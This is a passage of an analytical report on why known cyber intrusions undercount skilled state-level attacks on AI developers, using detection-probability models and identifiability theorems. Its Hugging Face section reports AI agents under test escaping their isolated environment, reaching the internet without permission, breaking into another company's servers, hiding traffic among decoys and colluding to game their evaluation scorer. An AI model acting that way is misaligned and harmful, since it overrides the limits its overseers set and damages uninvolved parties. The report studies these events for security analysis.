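In the earlier example, the detection probability was 0.4 for criminal groups and 0.05 for top-tier actors. If attribution is always right, the bias changes sign when disclosure is eight times as likely for a top-tier intrusion as for a criminal one. If investigators recognise only half of top-tier cases as top-tier, the threshold doubles to sixteen. Attribution is an obstacle, since commercial firms linked an operation to a particular state with reasonable confidence in only 49% of cases.

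The table uses the same invented population, with 10 top-tier intrusions and 30 criminal ones a year, so the true top-tier share is 25%. It assumes that attribution is always correct.

| Disclosure chance, top-tier | Disclosure chance, criminal | Published top-tier cases a year | Published criminal cases a year | Top-tier share of published cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.8% |
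| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 6 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 51% |

In the first row, governments keep state attacks secret, and in the last, security firms rarely write about ordinary crime. Both happen, but a count of published reports can't show which has the larger effect, because it doesn't include the share of either kind of attack that gets disclosed.

In the last row, top-tier actors account for half of the published cases, twice their true share, so a reader of those reports would overestimate how common they are relative to criminals. Even so, the reports cover only one in forty top-tier intrusions. Selective publicity can reverse the bias in the mix of cases, but it can't add the cases that nobody detected, and λ₅ depends on how many of those there were. The recorded number of top-tier intrusions can exceed the true number only if other intrusions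 are falsely attributed to top-tier actors.

### How investigators judge skill

False claims that an intruder was skilled are likely because many people gain from making them. *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations*, by Ben Buchanan of the Belfer Center, describes three such incentives. A company that has lost its customers' data would rather blame a brilliant enemy than its own negligence. An insurance claim is more credible if the victim could not have prevented the attack. Security firms attract attention by finding dangerous opponents.

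TalkTalk, a British telecommunications company, called one 2015 breach "sophisticated and coordinated" and another, two months later, "significant and sustained". At least one of that year's breaches used a method that was many years old and easily blocked by basic precautions. The police arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old. An analyst who took TalkTalk's descriptions at face value might have recorded a top-tier attack.

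Investigators can also make the opposite error and place a top-tier team in a lower tier because it used common tools. Buchanan uses the term "conservation of sophistication" for the preference for the simplest method that will work. Simple public tools are cheap and make attribution harder, and operators lose little if they are discovered. By contrast, once investigators had found the Equation group, which Buchanan thinks was quite probably part of the US National Security Agency, they could spot its distinctive code in important networks around the world. The group had reserved its most advanced technique, a way of staying on a computer even after the owner wiped the hard drive, for very few victims. Researchers believe it used the technique only five times.

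An AI developer with weak defences is therefore more likely to mistake a top-tier actor for a criminal. Stronger defences would force the actor to use rarer methods, which would make its tier easier to identify if anyone detected them.

Selection affects judgements of an intruder's skill even when investigators read the evidence correctly, because they are more likely to see the intruder's failures than its successes. Suppose a top-tier team makes a serious mistake in 10 of every 100 operations. Defenders find half of those 10 and 2% of the other 90, or 6.8 operations on average. About 74% of the operations they find involve a serious mistake. Investigators who treat mistakes as a sign of low skill, as they reasonably might in a single case, will rate this team well below its usual standard.

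Publication then has a different effect, making APT28 look more impressive than its daily work would. Most of the commercial reports on the group in *A tale of two cybers* concentrate on its advanced methods, and only nine of the 57 mention its simple technique of tricking people into giving up their passwords.

Skill labels can also make the link between skill and detection true by definition. Analysts often call an intruder sophisticated partly because nobody noticed the intrusion for years. If they then find that sophisticated intruders have longer dwell times, the result reflects how they assigned the label. A sound test would grade skill by something other than time undetected, such as the difficulty of the target or the quality of the tools. Mandiant's espionage category avoids most of this circularity, but it doesn't measure skill.

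### Getting in and staying hidden

So far "skill" has meant both the ability to get in, which raises the true rate λ because more attempts succeed, and the ability to stay hidden, which lowers the detection probability *p*. A group that was good only at getting in would succeed often and appear in the data often, so its record would be a fair guide to its success. The groups that are best at getting in are missing from the data only to the extent that they also tend to be better at staying hidden.

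More skilled intruders are not always detected less often. Buchanan describes operators as having limited money and time, so effort spent on one part of a mission is unavailable for another. The makers of Stuxnet, the program that destroyed centrifuges, reportedly tested it at length but took less care to keep its code secure, and outsiders could discuss it in detail. The operators of another toolkit, Project Sauron, put great effort into concealment, using different infrastructure and techniques for each target so that finding one operation would not expose the rest. The toolkit ran for at least five years without public detection. An OC5 operation with a billion dollars and a thousand people should have to choose between concealment and other work less often than most.

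There is also a practical reason to expect skilled intruders to be detected less often. According to Kutscher, some espionage groups deliberately break in through network equipment that lacks standard monitoring. He adds that attackers in general now exploit a software flaw an average of seven days before its patch appears, so even a firm that updates promptly can be exposed. An intruder who can find unknown flaws in unmonitored equipment is therefore both more likely to get in and less likely to be detected. Buchanan likewise expects less sophisticated tools to be easier to detect, though he is generalising from cases and does not give a measured rate.

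### The Hugging Face intrusion

Skill at breaking in and skill at avoiding detection did not go together in July 2026, when AI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the company was testing how well an internal research model and another of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, which could use software tools and take many steps on their own, in an environment designed to isolate them from the internet.

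The agents found a previously unknown flaw in a software service and used it to get out. They then exploited login details left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run code on 41 of its production machines and download four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July.

Few human intruders could have managed this so fast, but the attack was not quiet. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face timeline of about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days, or more than 160 an hour. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that staff had detected the intrusion earlier that week. A language model sorting through security alerts had helped connect the signals. The intrusion was therefore detected within about five days of the break-in, a dwell time that is short even compared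 with Mandiant's overall median.

The agents concealed some of their activity, perhaps deliberately. They encrypted much of what they sent, and Hugging Face's analysts had to separate real damage from decoy activity. But the agents weren't spies, and the attack seems to have come mainly from their attempts to understand the program that scored their tests. According to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, that was the conclusion of staff from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, who spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

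Hugging Face detected an intrusion but could not attribute it. It disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI publicly took responsibility, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July. It learned the rest when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some login credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. A foreign intelligence service would not have contacted its victim, and without that contact the intrusion might have been recorded with no known attacker or under the wrong tier.

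OpenAI took longer to understand what the agents were doing inside its systems. On 26 May, agents gained internet access through the software service, and around then an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a test and decided not to stop the test. On 5 July, after an outage, investigators found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took it offline and fixed the known weaknesses, and the tests resumed two days later. The agents reached the internet again on 8 July. Redwood Research adds that, by OpenAI's account, the compromise of the company's infrastructure continued past 13 July.

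The alarms had worked, but the people who saw them had an innocent explanation, because the agents were supposed to be there and had been assigned to hack. The same agents were therefore easier to recognise as intruders in someone else's network than in their owner's. The probability of detection depends on both the intruder and the defender, so a figure from one firm may not apply to another. For example, an AI developer that routinely runs hacking tests has more innocent explanations for an alarm than most firms do.

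### Does AI weaken the link between skill and detection?

The Hugging Face case suggests that AI could weaken the link, by giving intruders the ability to get in without the ability to hide. A simple model shows why volume matters. If each action has an independent chance *q* of exposing the intruder, then *N* actions lead to detection with probability

*p* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ.

If *q*, the chance that any one action is detected, is one in 10,000, a careful human team that takes 500 actions has a 5% chance of being found. An agent that takes 17,600 actions has an 83% chance. To get back to 5%, the agent would need a *q* of about one in 340,000, which is about 34 times lower. Real actions are neither independent nor equally risky, so these figures only illustrate the scale of the problem for a noisy intruder.

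If top-tier actors handed their operations to agents like these, defenders would find more of their intrusions and the known record would become a better guide to λ₅. But a state's agents need not behave like ones that were trying to score well on a test. The state could limit the number of actions they take, or use them only for preparation and have people carry out the intrusion. The conservation of sophistication also suggests that a state would use cheap, noisy agents where it could tolerate discovery and its best teams where it could not, including against the targets of OC5 operations. The known record would then consist mostly of the agents' intrusions and leave out those of the best teams.

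AI also makes it harder to infer an intruder's skill from how they got in. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the operator's speed and autonomy, rather than its techniques, as what was new at Hugging Face. If a criminal group can rent that speed and a model that discovers unknown flaws, then using such a flaw will no longer indicate a top-tier actor. Investigators will have more trouble telling OC3 from OC4 or OC5, and *a*₅ will fall.

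There is still little direct evidence of how states use these tools. In 2025, Mandiant saw malicious programs that queried language models while running to avoid detection, which would strengthen the link between skill and low detection if the best groups learned to do it well. But Mandiant attributed the vast majority of that year's successful intrusions to ordinary human and system failures, and did not consider 2025 the year in which AI directly caused breaches. *Five Eyes Warns*, from the newsletter defensehub, relays a warning from the Five Eyes countries that AI-driven attacks are months away rather than years. The warning names no specific adversary, so it provides little evidence of what top-tier actors already do.

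Defenders use AI too. Hugging Face says it helped them reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days, although they had to run a model on their own machines after commercial models refused to process the attackers' code. Better tools raise *p*, but they may not raise it equally for all attackers. In the earlier example, a new tool doubled the detection probability for criminal groups from 0.4 to 0.8. If it also raised the probability for top-tier actors from 0.05 to 0.06, defenders would detect more of both, but criminals would go from 8 times as likely to be detected as top-tier actors to more than 13 times.

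Like every other sample of intrusions, the sample of AI-run intrusions so far leaves out the ones nobody detected. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called the breach at Hugging Face one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. Hugging Face could document it because the agents left more than 17,000 events in the logs. An intrusion by an agent that took a few hundred careful steps and deleted its logs would be much less likely to be documented.

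## Can the known intrusions alone reveal the hidden rate?

Dwell times suggest that top-tier actors have a low detection probability, but they don't show how low. Collecting more known intrusions or fitting a better model to them would not settle this, because a low rate of intrusions with good detection can produce exactly the same record as a high rate with poor detection. The true rate of top-tier intrusions is therefore not identifiable from known intrusions, which means that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it.

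### Two worlds with the same record

In the earlier invented example, a thousand firms have one known top-tier intrusion every two years on average. Here are two of the many scenarios that would produce that average.

| | Rare and often detected | Frequent and almost invisible |
|---|---|---|
| True top-tier intrusions a year | 0.625 | 50 |
| Detection probability, *p*₅ | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Known top-tier intrusions a year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
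| Chance of a year with none known | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| Chance of a year with one known | 30.3% | 30.3% |
| Chance of a year with two or more known | 9.0% | 9.0% |

Top-tier actors get in 80 times as often in the second world as in the first. But known intrusions form a Poisson process with rate λ₅*p*₅, so predictions about the counts depend only on that product. A century of observation would yield about 50 known intrusions in either world, with the same probability distribution over the years.

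*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) proves the same result for incidents that residents report, showing that one cannot determine the reporting rate from the number of observed incidents. Brennan and colleagues add that *p* = 1 is always a valid solution, so no count can contradict the belief that defenders catch every top-tier actor.

Dwell times don't reveal the hidden rate either. In the earlier model, where intruders are either discovered or leave first, quiet intruders had a 20% chance of being detected, and those caught had a mean dwell time of 80 days. Swapping the hazard rates of discovery and departure would raise the chance of detection to 80% but leave that mean dwell time unchanged.

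### Tsiatis's theorem

If the analyst knew whether every intruder was discovered or escaped, and when, they could calculate the share discovered. But they still couldn't tell how long the defender would have needed to find the intruders who escaped.

This follows from a theorem about competing risks, the study of several causes of death acting on the same animal. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, gives each animal a potential survival time for every cause, the age at which it would die if that were the only risk. The experimenter sees only the shortest of these times and the corresponding cause. For an intrusion, let *Y*₁ be the time to discovery if the intruder never left and the traces never expired, and let *Y*₂ be the time until the intrusion stops being discoverable. The analyst sees whichever comes first.

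Let *Q*ⱼ(*t*) be the probability that the race lasts beyond time *t* and then ends in outcome *j*. Tsiatis proved that whatever the functions *Q*ⱼ are, some pair of independent times would produce exactly the same ones. His proof constructs them by giving each outcome the hazard

*r*ⱼ(*t*) = −*Q*′ⱼ(*t*) / Σ*Q*ᵢ(*t*),

which is the rate at which races are ending in outcome *j* at time *t*, divided by the share of races still on. Any pattern that dependent times produce therefore has an independent twin, and no quantity of such data can show which is real.

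Researchers often assumed independence and were encouraged when the model fitted well. Tsiatis pointed out that a good fit does not confirm the assumption, since an independent model can always be made to fit.

The error can be large. In his worked example, the chance that both times exceed given values is

P(*Y*₁ > *t*₁, *Y*₂ > *t*₂) = exp(−*at*₁ − *bt*₂ − *ct*₁*t*₂),

with *a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.2 and, in one version, *c* = 0.02. Because *c* is positive, a long *Y*₁ tends to go with a short *Y*₂. His example concerns animals and arbitrary units of time, but for intruders it would mean that those who are hardest to find also leave soonest, as a skilled thief of model weights might. If the units are days and every intruder stayed, exp(−2), or 13.5%, would still be undiscovered after 20 days. An analyst who assumes independence calculates exp(−*at* − *ct*²/2) instead, which is exp(−6), or 0.25%.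 The analyst would conclude that almost nobody could stay hidden for 20 days, when about one intruder in seven could.

Later work gets around the theorem by adding assumptions. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989), by Heckman and Honoré, gives conditions under which explanatory variables restore identification in two standard families of models. *Dependent censoring based on copulas* (2021) uses a copula, a function that describes how two quantities depend on each other. It shows that the data determine the strength of the dependence if the researcher first chooses families of curves for both times and for the copula, and those families meet certain conditions. The paper acknowledges that this means giving up free-form curves. *Dependent Censoring Based on Geometric Optimization* (2026) also restores identifiability through a parametric model. Data can rule out a family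 of curves that fits badly, but a model that treats the two times as independent will still fit at least as well as the one the researcher chose.

All of these methods also need some record of the censored observations, and no such record exists for intruders nobody found.

### What firm characteristics can and cannot add

An analyst could instead compare firms. If known intrusions vary with a firm's size or security budget, that variation might seem to separate the true rate from detection. The usual tool is the Poisson-logit model, which Stoner and colleagues used for tuberculosis. For firm *i* it sets

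log λᵢ = α₀ + α₁*x*ᵢ and log(*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ)) = β₀ + β₁*w*ᵢ,

where *x* is a variable that affects how often intrusions happen and *w* one that affects how often they are found. The analyst has to decide which variable goes where.

Papadopoulos and Santos Silva (2008), in *Identification issues in models for underreported counts*, found that the formulas can leave two answers standing even when the analyst has accepted them completely. Replace every *p* by 1 − *p*, and multiply every λ by the odds of detection, *p*/(1 − *p*). The product stays the same:

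λ × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*) = λ*p*.

If the same variables appear in both formulas, the new values also fit the model, with different coefficients. The two versions can lead to opposite conclusions, as in this invented comparison.

| | Other firms | Leading AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Known intrusions | 8 | 4 |
| First version: true intrusions | 10 | 20 |
| First version: detection probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
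| Second version: true intrusions | 40 | 5 |
| Second version: detection probability | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In the first version, leading developers suffer twice as many intrusions as the other firms and find few of them. In the second, they suffer an eighth as many and find most of them.

Knowing in advance whether some variable raises or lowers the chance of detection would rule out one version. So would an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some variable changes the chance of detection but not the chance of intrusion. A security budget does not meet this requirement, because a well-funded team is better at both keeping intruders out and finding those who get in.

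A weak exclusion restriction may not help much. Papadopoulos and Santos Silva re-examined a textbook model of job offers received by 1,962 German men. The data recorded only the job changes that followed accepted offers. The model's exclusion restriction was that being single affected whether a man accepted an offer but not how many he received. In the textbook's solution, education reduced the number of offers (a coefficient of −0.32) and raised acceptance (3.73). They found a second solution in which education increased offers (3.25) and reduced acceptance (−3.58). The log-likelihoods, which measure fit, were −2039.35 for the first and −2039.13 for the second, so the data were only about 1.25 times as probable under the second solution as under the first. A researcher who found only one of these solutions would have had a well-fitting model and no sign that the other existed.

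Putting a variable in the wrong formula can do more harm than leaving it out. Stoner and colleagues simulated data in which one variable affected the true counts and another affected reporting. Their model recovered the true counts very well when both variables were assigned correctly, but when the two were swapped, it did worse than a model with neither. The data did not show the mistake. Stoner and colleagues advise leaving out a variable if there is serious doubt about where it belongs.

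Even with correct assignment, estimation can require a lot of data. In simulations by Brennan and colleagues with 50 observations, the estimates varied too much to show whether a variable raised or lowered reporting, however strong its true effect. In their simplified setting, the variance of the estimated effect is at least 2θ²/(*n*λ̄), where θ is the true effect, *n* the number of observations and λ̄ the average true count. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the effect would therefore take at least 200 true events, or at least 20 years of records for the thousand invented firms, which have ten top-tier intrusions a year. Unlike the previous problems, this one can eventually be solved with more data, but collecting enough may take longer than the useful life of any AI model.

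### How the tuberculosis researchers chose an answer

Stoner and colleagues had counts of recorded tuberculosis cases from 557 Brazilian regions over three years, but did not know of any region where the count was complete. They used unemployment, urbanisation, crowding and the indigenous share of the population to explain true incidence. They used the share of patients who began treatment within a day to explain how completely cases were reported, treating that share as a sign of how well-resourced local surveillance was.

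These variables could describe differences between regions but could not set the overall reporting rate. The researchers set it with a prior, a probability distribution representing what they believed before seeing the counts. They used a normal distribution for the log odds of reporting in an average region, with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.6. This puts the reporting rate at about 88%, with a 95% chance that it lies between 70% and 96%.

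The prior came from World Health Organization studies of under-reporting. The confidence intervals for their yearly estimates together ran from 73% to 100%. Matching those intervals gave a standard deviation of about 0.4, which the researchers raised to 0.6 after testing how much a wrong prior would matter.

Those tests simulated 100 places with an average reporting rate of 50% and gave the model only an imperfect stand-in for the variable that drove reporting. The model's 95% intervals for the true counts remained reliable unless the prior was both narrow and far from the truth. In one run the prior was centred on 65%, and the estimate moved towards the correct 50%. The prior therefore did not fully determine the estimate, presumably because the assumed formula for reporting also supplied some information. But the simulated data followed that formula, and nobody knows whether data on real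 intrusions do.

A prior for top-tier intrusions would have much less room for error in percentage points. The simulations suggested that a prior with a standard deviation of 0.4 could be off by a little under 0.5 in log odds before the intervals began to fail. Around the Brazilian figure of 88%, an error of that size is a few percentage points. If *p*₅ is really 5%, and the same tolerance applies, the prior would need to be centred between about 3% and 8%. A guess of 20% would be well outside that range.

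In the simulations, completely reported counts improved the estimates more than a tighter prior did. The equivalent for intrusions would be a group of firms in which every top-tier intruder was known to have been found, and it is hard to see how anyone could confirm that. The Brazilian correction was credible because other studies had already measured the reporting rate. The counts then helped to show where the missing cases were. Cases in the regions with the slowest treatment were about two-thirds as likely to be reported as cases in the regions with the fastest.

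### A floor and a conditional ceiling

Some conclusions survive without a prior. A detection probability cannot exceed 1, so the true rate cannot be lower than the known rate. If the analyst is also willing to assume that *p*₅ is at least some minimum, *p*ₘᵢₙ, then

known rate ≤ λ₅ ≤ known rate / *p*ₘᵢₙ.

The floor may fail if investigators wrongly label criminals as top-tier actors, but the opposite mistake only makes it lower than it could have been. If attribution or disclosure can fail, the ceiling requires *p*ₘᵢₙ to be a minimum for the overall probability that an intrusion is detected, attributed and disclosed.

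With 0.5 known top-tier intrusions a year among a thousand firms, the true rate is at least that high, or one every 2,000 years for an average firm. The upper limit depends on the lowest chance of detection we assume.

| Assumed minimum detection probability | Ceiling, intrusions a year among 1,000 firms | Ceiling for an average firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Once in 1,000 years |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | Once in 400 years |
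| 0.1 | 5 | Once in 200 years |
| 0.05 | 10 | Once in 100 years |
| 0.02 | 25 | Once in 40 years |
| 0.01 | 50 | Once in 20 years |
| None | No ceiling | No ceiling |

*Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes* (2024) applies the same approach to yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a firm has ever been compromised. An assumed cap on the chance of misreporting puts bounds on the true probability, and a lower cap gives tighter bounds. Suppose 1% of firms have a known compromise and there are no false alarms. If at most half of compromised firms fail to notice, the true share is between 1% and 2%. If as many as 99% may fail to notice, the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 100%.

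Epidemiologists faced the same problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) observed that it was easy to find a lower bound on the infection rate but hard to find an upper bound that was both credible and useful. Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population by 6 April 2020. Without any assumption about the people who weren't tested, the range of possible infection rates was more than 99 percentage points wide.

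They narrowed the range by assuming that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, since testing was mostly for those with symptoms or close contact with a case. They also assumed that between 10% and 40% of people who tested negative were infected. This put the infection rate between 0.1% and 51.7% in Illinois and between 0.8% and 64.5% in New York. These ranges were wide, but they could still correct a mistaken belief about the fatality rate. In Italy, the rate among all infected people could be no higher than 8.6%, although 12.5% of confirmed cases had died.

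A security analyst could try the same approach by assuming that firms nobody has investigated are no more likely to have been compromised than firms that called in investigators. This assumption is much less plausible for top-tier actors than it was for the virus. Firms call investigators when something seems wrong, and top-tier actors work to avoid being noticed. Investigated firms may therefore be mainly the victims of intruders who are easier to detect.

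The method also needs an upper limit on the share of firms with a clean investigation that were compromised anyway. The ceiling can never be lower than that limit, which was 40% in the COVID-19 calculation. For top-tier intrusions, the limit depends on how often a thorough search misses them, which is another version of the unknown detection probability.

Another constraint is that the total number of victims can't fall over time. Manski and Molinari note that anyone infected by an early date has also been infected by every later date, and the same is true of developers whose weights have been stolen. If investigators establish in 2026 that three of twenty developers had lost weights by 2024, then at least three had lost them by 2025 and 2026, even if nobody finds another theft. A credible upper limit for 2026 would also apply to the earlier years.

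### Why more data does not narrow the range

When few intrusions are known, chance makes the known rate uncertain. The true rate is also uncertain because the detection probability is unknown. Larger datasets reduce only the uncertainty due to chance. The table assumes that *p*₅ is at least 0.05 and that the count always matches the average of 0.5 known intrusions per thousand firms a year.

| Firm-years observed | Known top-tier intrusions | 95% interval for the known rate | Resulting range for the true rate |
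|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.16 to 1.17 | 0.16 to 23.3 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 0.37 to 0.66 | 0.37 to 13.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.46 to 0.55 | 0.46 to 10.9 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.5 | 0.5 to 10 |

The first tenfold increase in data narrows the range by almost half. Further data narrows it only slightly, and even unlimited data would leave the upper bound at twenty times the lower bound, because that ratio is 1/*p*ₘᵢₙ.

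Waiting longer has the same limit, since it adds only the intrusions that eventually surface. Stoner and Economou (2019) draw a similar distinction for dengue cases in Rio de Janeiro in *Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data*. They treat the "total observable count" as final after 26 weeks, but distinguish it from the true count, which may be higher.

A prior can hide the problem by producing a single estimate. Suppose one analyst is convinced that *p*₅ is close to 50% and another that it is close to 2%. With unlimited data, they will agree that there are 0.5 known top-tier intrusions a year, but the first will still put the true number at about 1 and the second at about 25. They disagree only about detection, so settling the question takes a different kind of evidence, such as a second, separately compiled list of intrusions. Evidence that raised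 the defensible minimum for *p*₅ from 0.01 to 0.05 would cut the ceiling from 50 intrusions a year to 10, which could not be done by adding more known intrusions, however many.

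## How do models that link detection to skill work, and do they correct the bias?

Because no one can tell from known intrusions how many others went undetected, some researchers model detection itself. They write one equation for how often something happens and another for how often anyone detects it, then fit both at once. In the invented three-tier example, a model in which more skilled intruders are less likely to be detected raises the estimate from 0.83 top-tier intrusions a year to about 5. That is much closer to the true figure of 10, but equally reasonable versions of the model give estimates from about 3 to more than 27, and all of them fit the known intrusions perfectly.

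### Two equations and one record

Let *s* be the intruder's skill, *v* a firm's attractiveness as a target, and *w* something that helps the firm find intruders. For firm *i*, a simple joint model is

log λᵢₛ = α₀ + α₁*s* + α₂*v*ᵢ and log(*p*ᵢₛ/(1 − *p*ᵢₛ)) = *a* − *bs* + *cw*ᵢ.

This is the Poisson-logit model from the tuberculosis study, with the intruder's skill added to both equations. The logit, on the left of the second equation, is the logarithm of the odds of detection. Each extra unit of skill divides those odds by e^*b*, so if *b* is positive, more skilled intruders are less likely to be detected.

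To fit the model, the analyst looks for the coefficients that make the known counts most probable. Known intrusions form a Poisson process with rate λ*p*, so the probability that a firm has *K* of them in a year is

exp(−λ*p*)(λ*p*)ᴷ/*K*!

Cohen (2007), in *Gains, Claims and Pains*, uses the same formula for safety violations in workplaces. Taking logarithms and adding over firms and skill levels gives the log-likelihood,

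Σ [*K*ᵢₛ log(λᵢₛ*p*ᵢₛ) − λᵢₛ*p*ᵢₛ − log *K*ᵢₛ!].

λ and *p* appear only as the product λ*p*, so the model can separate them only if their equations contain different variables or have different shapes.

For the top tier, the difference in shape almost disappears. When detection is rare, its probability nearly equals its odds (at *p* = 0.05 the two differ by about 5%), so

log(λ*p*) ≈ (α₀ + *a*) + (α₁ − *b*)*s* + α₂*v* + *cw*.

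The data then determine α₁ − *b* but not α₁ or *b* separately. If known intrusions fall by a factor of 4.5 with each unit of skill, α₁ − *b* is about −1.5. That could mean α₁ is −0.5 and *b* is 1, in which case skilled intruders get in less often. It could also mean α₁ is 0.5 and *b* is 2, in which case they get in more often but hide much better.

### Feinstein's tax examiners

Feinstein (1990), in *Detection Controlled Estimation*, proposed this kind of model for violations of regulations that inspectors may miss. In its simplest form, a firm breaks the rules with probability *F*, and an inspector catches a violation with probability *G*. A violation is therefore recorded with probability *FG*. A clean record has probability 1 − *FG* and can mean either that the firm complied or that the inspector missed its violation.

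He then applied the method to American tax returns in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (1991). He used 2,267 returns from 1982 and 3,050 from 1985, all of which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had audited to measure compliance. One equation predicted how much income each taxpayer hid, using factors such as income, tax rate and marital status. The other predicted what fraction of that hidden income the examiner found, from none to all.

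In each year, 43 examiners handled at least 15 of the returns, enough for the model to estimate a separate detection rate for each examiner. Some found evasion on about 25% of their returns and others on more than 90%. Part of that gap could come from differences among the taxpayers, so the model compared examiners after adjusting for the kinds of returns they received.

Suppose two examiners check similar tax returns, and A finds evasion on 60% of them while B finds it on 30%. The taxpayers filed before anyone chose an examiner, so the examiner presumably had no effect on who cheated. B must therefore catch cheats at half A's rate. But if A misses nothing, 60% of taxpayers cheat, and if A catches three-quarters of cheats, 80% of taxpayers cheat. The comparison gives the ratio of the two detection rates but not the rates themselves, which depend on how many cheats A misses.

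Feinstein recognised that the method, in effect, picks out the best examiners in the data, gives them the highest detection rates, and measures everyone else against them. The best examiners' detection rate ranged from about 75% to over 90%, depending on the version of the model. He suggested giving a set of reference cases to outstanding examiners to check the level of these rates.

Overall, he estimated that examiners found about half of the hidden income. To get from detected to total evasion, he multiplied by 1.94 for 1982 and 1.96 for 1985, with 90% intervals of roughly 1.6 to 2.4. (His text treats the margins of 0.42 and 0.49 as 90% intervals, but his table labels them standard errors, which would make the intervals about 65% wider.)

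The best support for these figures is that they agree with an IRS estimate based on different evidence. Feinstein estimated a tax gap of $47 billion for people who filed returns in 1982, and the IRS estimated $46.2 billion. The IRS method drew on a 1976 study in which examiners rechecked returns using information that ordinary auditors lacked, and found considerable evasion that the first audit had missed.

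Other results were less reassuring. Overstated deductions leave a paper trail, so they should be easier to find than unreported income, but the model gave them a slightly lower detection rate. Senior examiners did worse than junior ones in 1982 (37% against 50%) but better in 1985 (52% against 34%). Feinstein thought the senior staff might have improved, though the reversal could also mean the estimates were unstable.

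He also tried a version that let evasion and detection be correlated beyond what the measured variables explained. The estimated correlation was 0.8, perhaps because examiners look harder at suspicious returns. For intrusions, the correlation would probably be negative, since the intruders who succeed most often may be the hardest to find. The 0.8 estimate may also be unreliable, because this version had a log-likelihood of −3582, lower than the −3364 of the simpler version, which is a special case of it. That should not happen if both fits used the same data and reached their maximum.

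An equivalent study of intrusions would send investigators of differing ability to similar firms. If the best team found one top-tier intrusion in ten and the next best found one in twenty, the results would show that the best team's detection rate was twice as high, but not that it had missed 90% of such intrusions.

### How much the shape of a curve can reveal

Cohen explains how the logit formula can, in principle, supply the missing level. If something multiplies the odds of detection by a fixed factor, the probability of detection, *p*, rises by almost the same factor when it is near zero but hardly moves when it is near 1. How known counts change over several equal steps should therefore show where on the curve the firms are. In his analysis, this generally requires a variable that has at least three values and affects only one of the two processes.

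Feinstein had written that the level is formally unidentifiable only when both equations are exponentials. Cohen found other cases where it is unidentifiable, including models with straight-line formulas and models where the same variables drive both processes. But even a model that passes his checks can need an unrealistic amount of data.

Take three groups of firms that each suffer 2,000 top-tier intrusions. Each step up in monitoring doubles the odds of detection and changes nothing else. If *p* is 0.05 in the first group, it is 0.095 in the second and 0.174 in the third, so the expected known counts are 100, 190.5 and 347.8. Write *R*₁ and *R*₂ for the second and third counts divided by the first. Because the odds change by the same factor at each step,

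1/*p* = (2/*R*₁ − 1 − 1/*R*₂) / (1/*R*₁² − 1/*R*₂),

where *p* is the detection probability in the first group. With the expected counts, this gives exactly 0.05. The table keeps the first two counts at their expected values and varies the third.

| Known intrusions in the third group | Implied *p* in the first group | Implied true intrusions in the first group |
|---|---|---|
| 330 | 0.108 | 923 |
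| 347.8 (expected) | 0.050 | 2,000 |
| 360 | 0.009 | 10,600 |
| 365 | No solution | No solution |

The third count has a standard deviation of about 19, so chance alone would often produce any of these results. Even this poor estimate needs 6,000 top-tier intrusions, which would take 600 years to accumulate at the thousand invented firms.

Cohen ran into both problems, a doubtful variable and sparse data, when he studied 1,963 planned inspections of American paper manufacturers between 1995 and 2005. Inspectors cited an average of 2.75 serious violations per inspection. His model assumed that the length of a case affected detection but not the number of violations. He admitted this was doubtful, since a case may last longer because inspectors found many violations early on or because the firm appealed. But without that variable, the model was no longer identifiable.

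He replaced it with a measure of the inspector's suspicion, built from the length of the case and the model's own estimate of the violations. With this measure, he estimated an average detection probability of 51% and a true number of violations of about six per inspection. But only 17 of the inspections came with advance notice, and the estimated effect of notice on the log odds of detection was 17.25, with a standard error of 2,097. An analyst with only a handful of known top-tier intrusions would probably get similarly imprecise estimates.

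### Looking for something that affects only detection

An exclusion restriction for top-tier intrusions can fail because attackers choose targets by their defences, or because firms improve their defences after an attack.

These failures can push the estimate in opposite directions. Suppose better monitoring doubles *p*₅ from 0.05 to 0.10. If top-tier actors avoid well-monitored firms and break into them half as often, the number of known cases will be the same with or without the monitoring, and an analyst will conclude that it doesn't improve detection. If instead the most heavily attacked firms buy the monitoring, and they suffer twice as many intrusions as other firms, they will have four times as many known cases, and the analyst will conclude that monitoring quadruples detection.

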